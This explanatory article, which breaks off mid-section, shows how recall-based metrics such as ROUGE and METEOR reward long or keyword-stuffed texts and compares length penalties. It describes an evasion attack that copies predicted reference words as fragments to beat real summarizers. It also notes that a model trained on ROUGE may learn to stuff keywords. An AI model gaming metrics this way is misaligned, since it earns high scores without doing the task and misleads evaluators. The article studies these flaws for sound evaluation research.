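# How long and keyword-filled answers inflate recall-based text metrics, and what length penalties do about it

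## How does a recall-based metric score a text?

A recall-based metric scores a text by the share of expected content it contains. Someone first specifies this content, either by writing a reference text or by listing facts. A program, now often a language model, then checks how much of it appears in the text being scored. Researchers developed the best-known metrics of this kind in the early 2000s to evaluate automatic summaries of news articles, and developers now grade long chatbot answers on the same principle.

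A recall-based metric counts only the expected items, so anything else in the text doesn't lower the score. A longer text therefore has more chances to match an item, and a text full of likely words (a practice known as keyword stuffing) can score well without forming an answer. How much this weakness matters depends on what counts as an item and whether the metric penalizes the rest of the text. Both factors are easiest to see in the older metrics, which compare words.

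### Recall, precision and F1

A recall-based metric compares a text with a reference, which is a human-written text or a list of expected facts. A program splits both into units and counts how many they share. The simplest unit is a single word. More generally, the unit is an n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive words. For example, "twenty people" is a bigram (n = 2), and a ten-word text contains nine bigrams.

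Write M for the number of shared units, r for the number of units in the reference and c for the number in the text under test. Then:

- Recall = M / r, the share of the reference's units that appear in the text.
- Precision = M / c, the share of the text's units that appear in the reference.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2M / (r + c).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and lies nearer to the lower of the two, so high recall alone does not produce a high F1. A more general version, F-beta, has a setting β for the weight of recall:

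F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision)

At β = 1 this is F1. As β grows, precision matters less and less, until only recall remains.

Counting M requires a rule about repeated words. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), the paper that introduced a precision-based metric for machine translation, gives the example of a "translation" that repeats the word "the" seven times, where the reference is "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the output occurs in the reference, so its naive precision is 7/7. The paper corrects this by clipping, which means that a word is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the precision drops to 2/7. Recall needs the same rule, because without it the seven words would give a recall of 7/6 on this six-word reference. The ROUGE code in MMEval, a library of evaluation metrics,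 applies the rule by counting each n-gram as many times as it occurs in the output or in the reference, whichever is smaller.

Clipping removes the reward for repeating words, but a text can still gain recall by including many different words. Each added word raises M by one if it matches a reference word the text had not yet covered, and otherwise leaves M unchanged. Since r depends only on the reference, adding words can never lower recall, no matter how many of them fail to match. Precision does fall with each word that fails to match, because c grows and M does not.

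When there are several reference translations, recall can favor a worse translation. Suppose three translators render the same sentence as "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The output "I always invariably perpetually do" contains every word that any of them used, so it has higher recall than "I always do", which is plainly the better translation. For that reason, Papineni and colleagues left recall out of BLEU and paired precision with a penalty for texts that are too short.

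### ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L

Summarization instead adopted a recall-based family of metrics called ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, published it as a software package for scoring summaries. It became one of the most common metrics in language research, and Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, found 2,834 machine learning papers that report ROUGE scores.

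ROUGE-N measures n-gram recall, which is the clipped number of n-grams that the summary shares with the reference, divided by the number of n-grams in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. When there are several references, Lin takes the best score against any one of them. The two translations above then tie at 1.0, because each contains all of "I always do". According to *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005), the software instead averages over the references by default, and the best match is an option that came with version 1.5. With averaging, the stuffed translation scores 1.0 and the good one scores 0.78.

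ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference. Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". The candidates describe opposite events, but each shares three single words and one bigram ("the gunman") with the reference, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 score them equally. The longest common subsequence has three words for the first candidate ("police the gunman") and two for the second ("the gunman"), so their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.50.

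ROUGE-L is formally an F-beta score, which combines precision and recall. But for the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), the yearly summarization contest whose data Lin used, β was so large that only recall counted.

### A sentence and a word list

A small invented case shows how far these measures can disagree. The reference has ten words:

"The storm killed twenty people and left thousands without power."

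Text A is a short sentence of six words, one of which ("Monday") is not in the reference:

"The storm killed twenty people Monday."

Text B is a list of twenty words that someone might expect in a report about a storm:

"storm hurricane wind rain flood killed injured people thousands homes power damage insurance coast rescue governor twenty left without and"

| Unit | A: recall | A: precision | A: F1 | B: recall | B: precision | B: F1 |
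|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words (ROUGE-1) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Bigrams (ROUGE-2) | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Longest common subsequence (ROUGE-L) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The list scores far higher on single-word recall because it contains nine of the reference's ten words, missing only "the". A reader couldn't tell from it whether twenty people died or twenty homes lost power. Eleven of its words match nothing in the reference, but recall would be the same without them.

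The sentence has an F1 of 2 × 5 / (10 + 6) = 0.625, slightly higher than the list's 2 × 9 / (10 + 20) = 0.60. If the list had "the" in place of "governor", its F1 would be 0.67, higher than the sentence's. Weighting recall slightly more than precision also puts the list ahead. At β = 1.2, the original list scores 0.64 and the sentence 0.60. Grusky found that nearly every paper on automatic image captions reports ROUGE with β = 1.2 by accident, apparently because someone misunderstood two of the software's parameters.

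The list scores zero on ROUGE-2, which counts bigrams, because no two neighbouring words in it are neighbours in the reference. A fair rewording can also score zero. "A hurricane left twenty dead" reports the deaths fairly but shares no bigram with the reference. Longer n-grams do not always match human judgements better, either. When Lin compared the metrics with human scores for summaries of about ten words, a task where entries could be plain keywords, the correlation was 0.96 for ROUGE-1 and only 0.75 for ROUGE-2. ROUGE-2 did better on 100-word summaries of single articles in the 2001 contest, with a correlation of 0.84 against 0.76 for ROUGE-1.

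The sentence and the list tie at 0.50 on ROUGE-L recall. The list scores that high because five of its words ("storm killed people thousands power") happen to appear in the same order as in the reference. The tie also depends on where sentences end. For summaries of several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with every summary sentence separately and pools the matching words. If the list had a full stop after every word, each word would count as a sentence, order would no longer matter, and the list's recall would rise to 0.90. Sentence boundaries affect ordinary summaries as well. When Grusky scored a standard baseline without splitting it into sentences, its ROUGE-L fell by about 11 points on the 100-point scale that most papers use.

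Another ROUGE metric, ROUGE-S, counts pairs of words that occur in the same order in both texts, however far apart they are. The list scores higher than the sentence even though the metric is sensitive to order. The list contains 26 of the reference's 45 ordered pairs, a recall of 0.58, and the sentence contains 10, a recall of 0.22. Lin recognized that distant pairs produce spurious matches and proposed limiting the gap between the two words.

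### Why recall was enough for summaries of a fixed length

Despite its weaknesses, recall made sense for DUC, the contest for which Lin built the metric. Human assessors there went through a human-written summary unit by unit and marked how much of each unit the system's summary expressed. The average of those marks, called the coverage score, is a kind of recall. Lin and Hovy (2003), in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, wanted an automatic substitute for it, and they preferred recall to BLEU's precision because the human procedure was "essentially recall-based".

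The contest also set the length of the summaries, at 100 words for a single article, which limited the padding that precision would otherwise have had to penalize. If a summary and its reference have the same number of words, then c = r, so recall, precision and F1 are equal. Every wasted word takes the place of one that could have matched. When the storm list is cut to its first ten words, the only matches left are "storm", "killed", "people" and "thousands", and its recall drops from 0.90 to 0.40, below that of the sentence. Ten better-chosen words would still beat the sentence, so a cap limits padding but not guessing. In the 2005 notes, Lin says the early software printed only recall because the summary length was fixed, and adds that precision and F-measure are useful when nobody enforces a target length.

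The good correlations with human judgment come from the same setting. The systems were built to write summaries under a length limit, and the human score covered only content. The DUC assessors rated grammar, cohesion and coherence separately, as Lin and Hovy describe. A list like Text B would presumably have done badly on those ratings, but ROUGE was a stand-in only for the coverage score. A correlation of 0.98 for ROUGE-1 in the 2002 contest is therefore decent evidence about 100-word summaries from the systems of the day, but not much evidence about word lists or texts with no length limit.

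Without a length limit, recall can reward a text that doesn't shorten its source at all. In *Extractive Summarization*, Verma and Lee (2017) scored each complete news article from the 2002 contest as if it were a summary of itself. Against human summaries of 100 words, the articles averaged a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.91 and a ROUGE-2 recall of 0.56. No system that only copies sentences from an article can get a higher recall than one that copies the whole article.

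Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) note in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* that evaluations had until recently compared summaries of the same target length, and that neural systems dropped this requirement. Researchers responded by moving to F1. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) says that researchers in single-sentence summarization adopted F1 to compare models whose outputs differ in length.

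F1 over the full text is now the standard way to report ROUGE, but many authors still call the metric "recall-oriented", and Grusky suspects that this confusion has affected published scores. For a baseline that copies the first three sentences of a news article, reporting recall instead of F1 adds 10.88 points to ROUGE-1, while the average gap between the top five models on the same task was 0.50 points.

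## How much does length alone raise a score, and does counting precision stop it?

In a 2016 paper on neural summarization, Nallapati and colleagues argued briefly that recall favors longer summaries and that F1 solves this problem because it can penalize them. According to Sun and colleagues, the rest of the field then adopted F1 without further discussion. But F1 penalizes length only beyond a certain point. In the news data that Sun and colleagues examined, F1 kept rising until summaries reached about 100 words. Every system they compared produced shorter summaries than that, and at those lengths even a program that picked sentences at random gained about five points by picking more of them.

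### When an extra word raises the score

Appending text never lowers recall, because every existing match stays in place. (Inserting can lower it, because a new word between "twenty" and "people" breaks up a bigram that may have matched.)

F1 equals 2M / (c + r), where M is the number of matches, c the length of the text and r the length of the reference, so a word that fails to match costs something. Suppose the next word has a chance p of matching a reference word that the text has not yet covered. Adding it changes the expected F1 to 2(M + p) / (c + r + 1). This is an improvement if

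(M + p)(c + r) > M(c + r + 1),

which simplifies to

p > M / (c + r) = F1 / 2.

Adding a word raises the expected F1 whenever the word's chance of matching is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, the chance must be above 20%.

The same rule holds for a whole sentence if p stands for the share of its words that match. A 50-word text that shares 20 words with a 50-word reference has an F1 of 0.40. Adding a ten-word sentence raises F1 to 0.418 if three of the new words match, leaves it at 0.40 if two match, and lowers it to 0.382 if only one does. With three matches, precision drops from 0.40 to 0.38, but recall rises from 0.40 to 0.46, which outweighs the loss.

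An extra word raises the expected F1 if its chance of matching the reference is more than half the current F1. That threshold is 40% at an F1 of 0.80 and 5% at 0.10, and it never exceeds 50% because F1 never exceeds 1. F1 therefore discourages padding less in a bad answer than in a good one.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the equivalent result for programs that attach labels to items, such as subject terms to medical articles. Given the probability that each label is right, a program maximizes F1 by attaching every label whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. The paper also shows that a program with no useful information, which gives every item the same probability, does best by attaching the label to every item, however rare the label is. By the same reasoning, a text system with no information about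 which of its candidate words are in the reference does best under F1 by including all of them.

In real texts, p, the share of added words that match the reference, falls as the answer gets longer. Clipping limits how often a word can count, so the common words of the reference are soon used up and later sentences match less. F1 peaks when p has dropped to half the F1 score.

For F-beta, which can be written as (1 + β²)M / (c + β²r), the same steps give

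p > F-beta / (1 + β²).

When a metric gives recall more weight, an extra word needs a lower chance of matching to raise the score. METEOR, a translation metric that also matches word stems and synonyms, is an extreme case. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, combined precision P and recall R as 10PR / (R + 9P), which is F-beta with β = 3. With this formula, an extra word raises the score on average if its chance of matching exceeds a tenth of the current score.

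They had evidence for favoring recall. Across seven Chinese-to-English translation systems, recall alone correlated at 0.941 with human ratings, against 0.752 for precision. But F1 already reached 0.948, and the 9-to-1 weighting raised that only to 0.952, while setting the bar for added words at a fifth of F1's. The lower bar probably did little harm in translation, where the source sentence largely determines how long the output should be. Lavie and Agarwal (2007) later tuned *Meteor*'s weights to fit human ratings of English translations and got a β of about 2.1, which still favors recall.

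The table compares these settings for a text whose precision and recall are both 0.40, so every version of the score is also 0.40.

| Score | β | Chance of matching above which an extra word pays |
|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 0 | 40% |
| F1 | 1 | 20% |
| F1.2, as in image captioning | 1.2 | 16% |
| METEOR's 2007 weighting | about 2.1 | 8% |
| METEOR's original weighting | 3 | 4% |
| Recall alone | no limit | 0% |

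METEOR also deducts up to half of the score if the matching words are scattered instead of forming unbroken runs. This slightly reduces the gain from adding stray matching words. In the original version, if the 20 matches in the 50-word text form ten runs, the share of added words that must match to raise the score goes from 4% to about 5%.

The choice of β affects scores even when no one pads their summaries. Grusky traced the accidental F1.2 scores in image captioning to a Microsoft software package, which is also the most popular one for scoring reading comprehension. For identical summaries, F1.2 is 1.33 points higher than F1 on ROUGE-1 and 1.21 points higher on ROUGE-L. Reporting recall instead of F1 raises scores far more, by 10.88 points on ROUGE-1, 5.00 on ROUGE-2 and 9.92 on ROUGE-L. Only 5% of the papers in Grusky's review list their ROUGE settings, so readers often can't check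 which version a paper used.

Recall exceeds F1 only when a text is longer than its reference, so the gap between the two scores is an effect of length. Grusky's three-sentence baseline, Lead-3, has an F1 of around 40 and a recall 10.88 points higher, which implies that its summaries are roughly one and a half times as long as the references.

### F1 as summaries get longer

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of length on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles whose references are human-written highlights. They varied the length of summaries from four systems:

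- Lead, which takes sentences from the start of the article.
- Random, which takes sentences from anywhere in it.
- TextRank, which takes the sentences most central to the article, judged by their links to its other sentences.
- Pointer-Generator, a neural network that can copy words from the article or produce its own.

The first three ran with length limits from 50 to 300 words. The neural network covered a narrower range because long outputs took too much computing power.

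As summaries got longer, recall kept rising and precision fell. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined gradually, and no system scored higher above 100 words than it had with a shorter summary. The ROUGE-2 curves had the same shape. Below 100 words the systems' curves cross, so which of two systems ranks higher can depend on how long their summaries are.

F1 kept rising well past the length of the reference. Lead-3 summaries average 85 words in this data, so if they are one and a half times as long as the references, the references average about 55 words. For random sentences, F1 levels off at about 0.30. By the rule above, this happens when only about 15% of the words in an added sentence match reference words not already matched.

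Comparing meanings instead of words didn't remove the pattern. Sun and colleagues used five methods to convert the Lead summaries and the references into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. With all five, the similarity between summary and reference rose with summary length up to about 100 words, then leveled off or, with one method, fell slightly.

### Dividing by a random summary of the same length

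To see how much this affected published comparisons, Sun and colleagues rescored 16 systems whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words. For each system, they calculated the ROUGE-1 F1 of randomly chosen sentences of the same average length. This random score rose from 0.245 at the shortest length to 0.296 at the longest, or 5.1 points on the usual 100-point scale. The increase is about ten times the average gap Grusky found between the top five models on this task.

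They then divided each system's F1 by the random score. A normalized score of 1.35 means the system's F1 is 35% higher than that of random sentences of the same length. The table shows half of the systems, with their ranks among all 16.

| System | Average words | F1 | Random F1 | Normalized score | Rank by F1 | Rank by normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, Transformer version | 53 | 0.410 | 0.266 | 1.541 | 2 | 1 |
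| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 | 1 | 2 |
| Latent model, compressed sentences | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 | 14 | 3 |
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 | 5 | 5 |
| Latent model, full sentences | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 | 3 | 6 |
| Lead-3 | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 | 4 | 11 |
| TextRank, 50-word limit | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 | 15 | 13 |
| TextRank, 70-word limit | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 | 12 | 15 |

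After scores are normalized for length, Lead-3 drops from fourth place to eleventh. Many papers had reported neural systems that failed to beat this baseline, but its summaries were also the longest in the comparison. Pointer-Generator with coverage, which is trained to avoid repetition, scores below Lead-3 on F1 but above it after normalization. TextRank has a higher F1 with a 70-word limit than with a 50-word limit, and normalization reverses that order too.

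Some systems scored higher for reasons other than length. The latent model with full sentences beats Lead-3 on both scores, at almost the same length. The two bottom-up systems, which first select what to copy and then write the summary, rank highest on both scores. Across all 16 systems, the rank correlation between score and length falls from 0.50 to about 0.21.

The biggest jump, from fourteenth place to third, is harder to interpret. The latent model that compresses its sentences makes this jump even though it writes 39 words fewer than the version that keeps them whole and its F1 is almost five points lower. Plain F1 may have undervalued a good summarizer, or dividing by the random score may overcorrect. Sun and colleagues note that short summaries can more easily beat a random baseline by a large margin. The method also needs a source document to draw random sentences from, so it can't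 be applied directly to an answer written from general knowledge.

### People also rate longer summaries higher

If longer summaries really are better, removing the effect of length would remove part of what the score should measure. In a small study, Sun and colleagues had online workers rate six systems' summaries of 60 news articles from 1 to 7. The average rating for informativeness had a correlation of 0.96 with average summary length.

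With six systems, other differences between them could have produced that figure. In a second experiment the workers therefore rated summaries from a single system, Lead, at four lengths:

| Word limit | Average words | Informativeness | Verbosity rating (higher means less verbose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.0 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 70 | 53.4 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 90 | 75.1 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 110 | 92.5 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

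Informativeness rose at every step. The shortest summaries got the best rating for verbosity, but beyond that there was no clear trend.

This doesn't show that F1 treats length correctly. Raters judged informativeness by how well a summary captured the article's key points. That measures recall, so adding sentences to a summary shouldn't lower its rating. Sun and colleagues concluded that human ratings need a correction for length too. When they divided each system's informativeness by the rating expected for a Lead summary of the same length, Lead-3 fell from first place to fifth of six, and an idealized extraction system rose from last to first. However, that system's summaries averaged 31 words, shorter than any in the second experiment, so its new score relies on an extrapolation.

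The study doesn't show how long readers want summaries to be. Its longest summaries were about 90 words, and nobody had to weigh a longer summary against the time it takes to read.

### Which other metrics favor length?

Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, tested 14 metrics on summaries that three language models wrote of news articles, how-to guides and Reddit posts. They compared each summary only with others whose source texts and references were of similar length, so that long articles with long references would not distort the results.

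They also needed to separate length from quality, since a longer summary might score higher because it is better. So they shuffled the summaries and scored each against the reference for a different text. No summary is a good match for a random reference, so any advantage longer ones still have must come from the metric.

For the news articles, the table shows how much the predicted score changes, on a 100-point scale, when a summary moves up ten percentiles in length.

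| Metric | Correct references | Shuffled references |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | +0.72 | +0.46 |
| ROUGE-2 | +0.39 | +0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| METEOR | +0.72 | +0.33 |
| chrF (sequences of characters) | +1.33 | +0.95 |
| BERTScore (embeddings of words) | +0.27 | −0.42 |

Nearly two-thirds of length's effect on ROUGE-1 remains when the summary is about a different subject. Each step up in length adds little, but the nine steps from the shortest tenth of the summaries to the longest add up to roughly six points, close to what Sun and colleagues found for random sentences.

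After shuffling, ROUGE-2 lost almost all its length effect on the news articles, presumably because two unrelated texts share few bigrams. But on the how-to guides, 0.44 of the original 1.10 points remained, so counting bigrams does not reliably prevent the effect. BERTScore fell with length in all three shuffled collections. Guo and Vosoughi suggest that a longer text dilutes the meaning the metric compares.

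Their correction uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model that here predicts a score from the summarizer and the lengths of the source, reference and summary. It makes one prediction for the summary's actual length (G) and one for the length of the reference (R). The adjusted score is

adjusted score = s − α × s × (G − R) / G,

where s is the original score and α sets how much of the difference to remove. If a summary scores 40 and the model predicts 38 at its actual length and 35 at the reference's length, the adjusted score with α = 1/4 is 39.2. Guo and Vosoughi included α because some of the difference may reflect quality.

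The correction was tested on 14 summarizers that human experts had rated for coherence. Each metric's ranking of the summarizers was compared with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With α = 1/4, the average agreement rose by 0.1. METEOR improved most, from 0.30 to 0.61. Nine of the 14 metrics improved, four didn't change, and one got worse.

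Only ROUGE-1 got worse, falling from 0.36 to 0.30. Dividing by random sentences, as Sun and colleagues had proposed, lowered it further, to 0.25. With 14 systems, a drop of 0.06 means only about three of the 91 pairs changed order, so this is weak evidence against either correction. The gains are also less certain than they look, because Guo and Vosoughi tried nine values of α and picked the best one on the same 14 systems. Coherence is also an odd standard for word-overlap metrics, which measure content. A correction could make them better at measuring content without bringing them closer to coherence ratings.

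### ROUGE in 2025 and 2026

ROUGE is still the default metric for summaries. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) found it in 79% of the summarization papers they surveyed from recent language-technology conferences. The next most common reference-based metric, BERTScore, appeared in 44%.

ROUGE's agreement with human ratings has weakened as summaries have improved. Casola and colleagues had three graduate students rate summaries that four language models wrote of 48 documents in 12 genres. ROUGE F1 had little or no correlation with the ratings of individual summaries. The correlation was higher, though still weak, for news summaries by systems from 2017 to 2019. The sample is small, but the ratings suggest one reason for the decline. The students typically scored the models' summaries higher than the human-written ones, and when readers prefer the models' summaries,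 similarity to a human reference is no longer a good sign of quality.

A score also depends heavily on whose summary serves as the reference, and a correction for length would not fix that. Casola and colleagues scored human summaries of the same news article against one another, and the average ROUGE-L was only 28.5 out of 100. When each document had a single reference, swapping in another equally plausible set of references often changed the ranking of the systems.

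Other papers report similar disagreements with human ratings. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) cites studies in which people clearly preferred summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model, to those by older specialized models, even though the older models' summaries had much higher ROUGE scores. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of research on describing code in words, lists several studies in which ROUGE and BLEU scores agreed only weakly with human ratings, while scores from language models used as judges agreed strongly.

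Some researchers now use ROUGE only as a secondary metric. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models answer German law exams, still calculates ROUGE but ranks the models by scores from a language-model judge that uses a detailed grading scheme. On 45 answers that people also graded, the judge's scores correlated with the human grades at 0.76.

When references are very short, F1 has the opposite problem: it penalizes length too much. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the common practice, in research on false statements by language models, of counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 against the reference is at least 0.3. If the reference is a five-word phrase and the answer contains all of it, every additional word lowers the score because there is nothing left to match. An answer of 29 words or more then counts as wrong. In the study's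 data, answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently fell below the cutoff whether or not they were correct.

The same study had three people check 200 answers. ROUGE's agreement with them was only 0.142, compared with 0.723 for a language-model judge. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE's figure is probably lower than it would be on typical answers. Incorrect answers also tended to be longer than correct ones in this data, so a length penalty will sometimes have produced the right verdict only because of an answer's length.

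## Can a string of keywords outscore a real summary?

The term "keyword stuffing" comes from web search, where site owners fill pages with likely search terms so that the pages rank higher. Google forbids this in its spam policies and notes that such keywords often appear in a list or out of context.

Strings of keywords can also score well on summary metrics. A program that only chains common words together could match a human-written summary on recall, and another that predicts which words the reference contains has beaten the best summarization systems of its day on F1.

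### Chaining frequent word pairs

The crudest way to build a string of keywords uses only the source text. A program counts how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs there, then joins the most frequent pairs together. The method is greedy, meaning it takes whichever next step looks best without planning ahead. If an article about a storm often contains "of the", "the storm" and "storm killed", the output might include "of the storm killed".

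This can raise recall because words that recur in a text tend to appear in summaries of it. The words needn't be important, since ROUGE-1 counts a match on "of" or "the" as much as a match on "storm". This equal weighting can also distort the scores of ordinary summaries. *ROUGE-K* (2024) gives an example with two machine-written summaries of one scientific paper. The summary that left out an important keyword got the higher ROUGE score because it shared a longer stretch of inessential wording with the reference.

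An invented example shows how a chain of keywords could beat a good summary. Suppose summaries are limited to 660 bytes (roughly, characters). The reference and a second human summary each have 110 words, averaging six bytes per word including the space. The program that builds the chain picks shorter words, averaging 4.4 bytes, so it fits in 150. If 44 words of the human summary and 45 words of the chain match the reference, the chain has slightly higher recall.

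| Measure | Chained word pairs | Human summary |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |

The chain wins on recall by one word but clearly loses on precision and F1. The early ROUGE software printed only recall, so it would have ranked the chain first. The title of Sjöbergh's *Older versions of the ROUGEeval summarization evaluation system were easier to fool* (2007) suggests that later versions were harder to fool.

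Scores on longer n-grams and ROUGE-L would usually reveal the trick too. A chain of frequent word pairs is unlikely to reproduce a run of three or four words from a reference, and its word order is unrelated to the order of events.

The length limit doesn't help here because it counts bytes, so the program fits in more words by choosing shorter ones. If the limit were 110 words and the chain matched at the same rate, the chain would have 33 matches and a recall of 30.

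### Predicting the words of the reference

A program that is good at guessing the words in a reference summary can score well even when the metric counts precision. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, built such a program for CNN/DailyMail, the news collection that Sun and colleagues used, and scored it with the F1 versions of ROUGE.

About three-quarters of the words in the reference summaries also occur in the articles, so a program can find most of a reference's words without writing anything new. The attack has two steps:

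1. A language model reads the article and predicts, for each word, whether it will occur in the reference zero times, once or twice. Mu and Lim trained a small model, RoBERTa, to do this on 287,226 articles with their references. Training took less than 14 hours on one older graphics processor.
2. A simple rule finds the longest unbroken run of predicted words in the article, copies it to the output and crosses those words off the list. It repeats this until no run of at least three words remains. A second version also accepts runs of two words.

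The output is a series of fragments. The table compares its average scores on 11,490 test articles with those of real summarizers. SimCLS (2021) had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L of the published systems compared.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 |
| PNBERT | 42.69 | 19.60 | 38.85 | 41.2 |
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 |
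| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 |
| Fragments of three or more words | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 |
| Fragments of two or more words | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 |

Both versions beat every real system on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, the first by only a few hundredths of a point and the second by more than 1.5 points. PNBERT scores highest on METEOR, followed by the second version. The METEOR figures are less certain because the paper gives a different score for the first version, 37.5, in another table.

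ROUGE-2 was harder to inflate because word pairs that straddle two fragments rarely match anything, and the version with shorter fragments scored lower. Even so, the first version would rank ninth among the 34 entries in Mu and Lim's longest comparison, ahead of many published summarizers. ROUGE-L takes word order into account but did not prevent inflated scores here. One likely reason is that each fragment keeps the article's word order and ends in a full stop, so a scorer that works sentence by sentence can match it separately.

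BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of exact words, is even easier to game. A summary consisting of a single full stop scores about 89.2 on average, while no real summarizer in the comparison scores above 88.85.

One of the articles is about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, whom England had dropped from its team. SimCLS produced a readable summary, including the sentence "Pietersen has been surplus to requirements since being sacked 14 months ago." The attack began with an almost normal sentence about his England career and ended with "three in the. the Ashes and he s." The ROUGE scores and the lengths of the texts give the number of matching words in each:

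| | SimCLS | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Words (the reference has 50) | 51 | 45 |
| Words matching the reference | 28 | 27 |
| Recall | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Precision | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 55.45 | 56.84 |
| ROUGE-2 (F1) | 18.18 | 21.51 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 41.58 | 44.21 |
| METEOR | 40.03 | 47.26 |

The fragments match one word fewer than the real summary but get a higher F1, because they contain fewer words that don't match. The SimCLS summary has extra words that form sentences, and a closing remark about a cricket tournament that the reference doesn't mention. In this case, the worse text scores higher because F1 penalizes extra words.

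A patient reader could still learn from the attack's fragments that Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey and was sacked 14 months ago. The trained model is good at choosing what to keep, which is one part of summarizing, and this raises its ROUGE score. But the experiment shows that a high ROUGE score isn't evidence that a system can write a summary.

### Would a readability check catch them?

Organizers of large evaluations could reject such texts. In the Document Understanding Conference, both kinds would have done very badly on the separate ratings for grammar and coherence. *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization* (Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues, 2012) treats automatic metrics as a way to emulate the manual scores from such evaluations. A metric can do that well for ordinary summarizers even if it fails on texts designed to inflate its scores.

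This is a good defence of the contests, but many papers have no such check. Mu and Lim cite a survey in which more than 90% of papers on neural text generation relied mainly on automatic scores, and about half relied on them alone. The check is also missing when developers train a model directly on ROUGE, which can teach the model to stuff its output with keywords even if nobody intends it.

Automatic checks are cheaper, but the two that Mu and Lim tried on 100 test articles gave mixed results. One compares grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, between the text and its reference. The fragments scored 0.168, almost the same as BART (0.170) and better than Pointer-Generator (0.131). The other uses a program that corrects grammar, and a higher score is worse. The fragments scored 2.64, while the real summarizers scored between 1.59 and 2.17. Part of that gap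 may come from a long run of symbols that Mu and Lim had put in front of the fragments to raise their BERTScore. The grammar check also ranked Pointer-Generator second best of the six real systems, although that system had the lowest ROUGE and METEOR scores.

A stricter grammar check would catch these fragments, but Mu and Lim expect that an attacker would then look for fluent sentences that are factually wrong.

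### Padding and stuffing

An answer can gain recall through padding, which adds many words that each have a low chance of matching the reference, or through keyword stuffing, which adds a few words that each have a high chance. A length penalty acts mainly on padding, so stuffing needs a different remedy.

Suppose a 50-word answer matches 20 words of a 50-word reference, so its recall and F1 are both 40. One writer pads the answer with 50 words, 15% of which match new words in the reference. Another adds ten well-chosen words, 60% of which do. The last column shows recall after a length penalty of half a point per added word.

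| Version | Words added | New matches | Recall | F1 | Recall with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40.0 | 40 |
| Padded | 50 | 7.5 | 55 | 36.7 | 30 |
| Stuffed | 10 | 6 | 52 | 47.3 | 47 |

The length penalty removes all of the gain from padding but less than half of the gain from keyword stuffing. F1 gives the same ranking, because adding a word raises F1 whenever the word's chance of matching is more than half the current F1 score.

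A harsher penalty could also stop the stuffing. Each stuffed word adds 1.2 points of recall on average, so the penalty would have to deduct more than that per word. But then an honest sentence in which a third of the words match would also lower the score, because its words add only about 0.7 points each. A penalty based on length alone deducts as much per word for a useful sentence as for a list of good guesses.

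The invented chain of word pairs is partly padding. It has 40 more words than the human summary and a lower share of matches, so a length penalty would lower its score. The output of Mu and Lim's program is much closer to pure keyword stuffing. In the Pietersen example, it is six words shorter than the real summary, so a length penalty would only increase its lead.

### Keywords and length in relevance judgments

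Researchers can also test the two tricks separately when a language model does the scoring. In search research, language models now often label how relevant a passage is to a query in place of human assessors, usually on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). This task is looser than checking an answer against a list of facts, but it is the one people invented keyword stuffing for.

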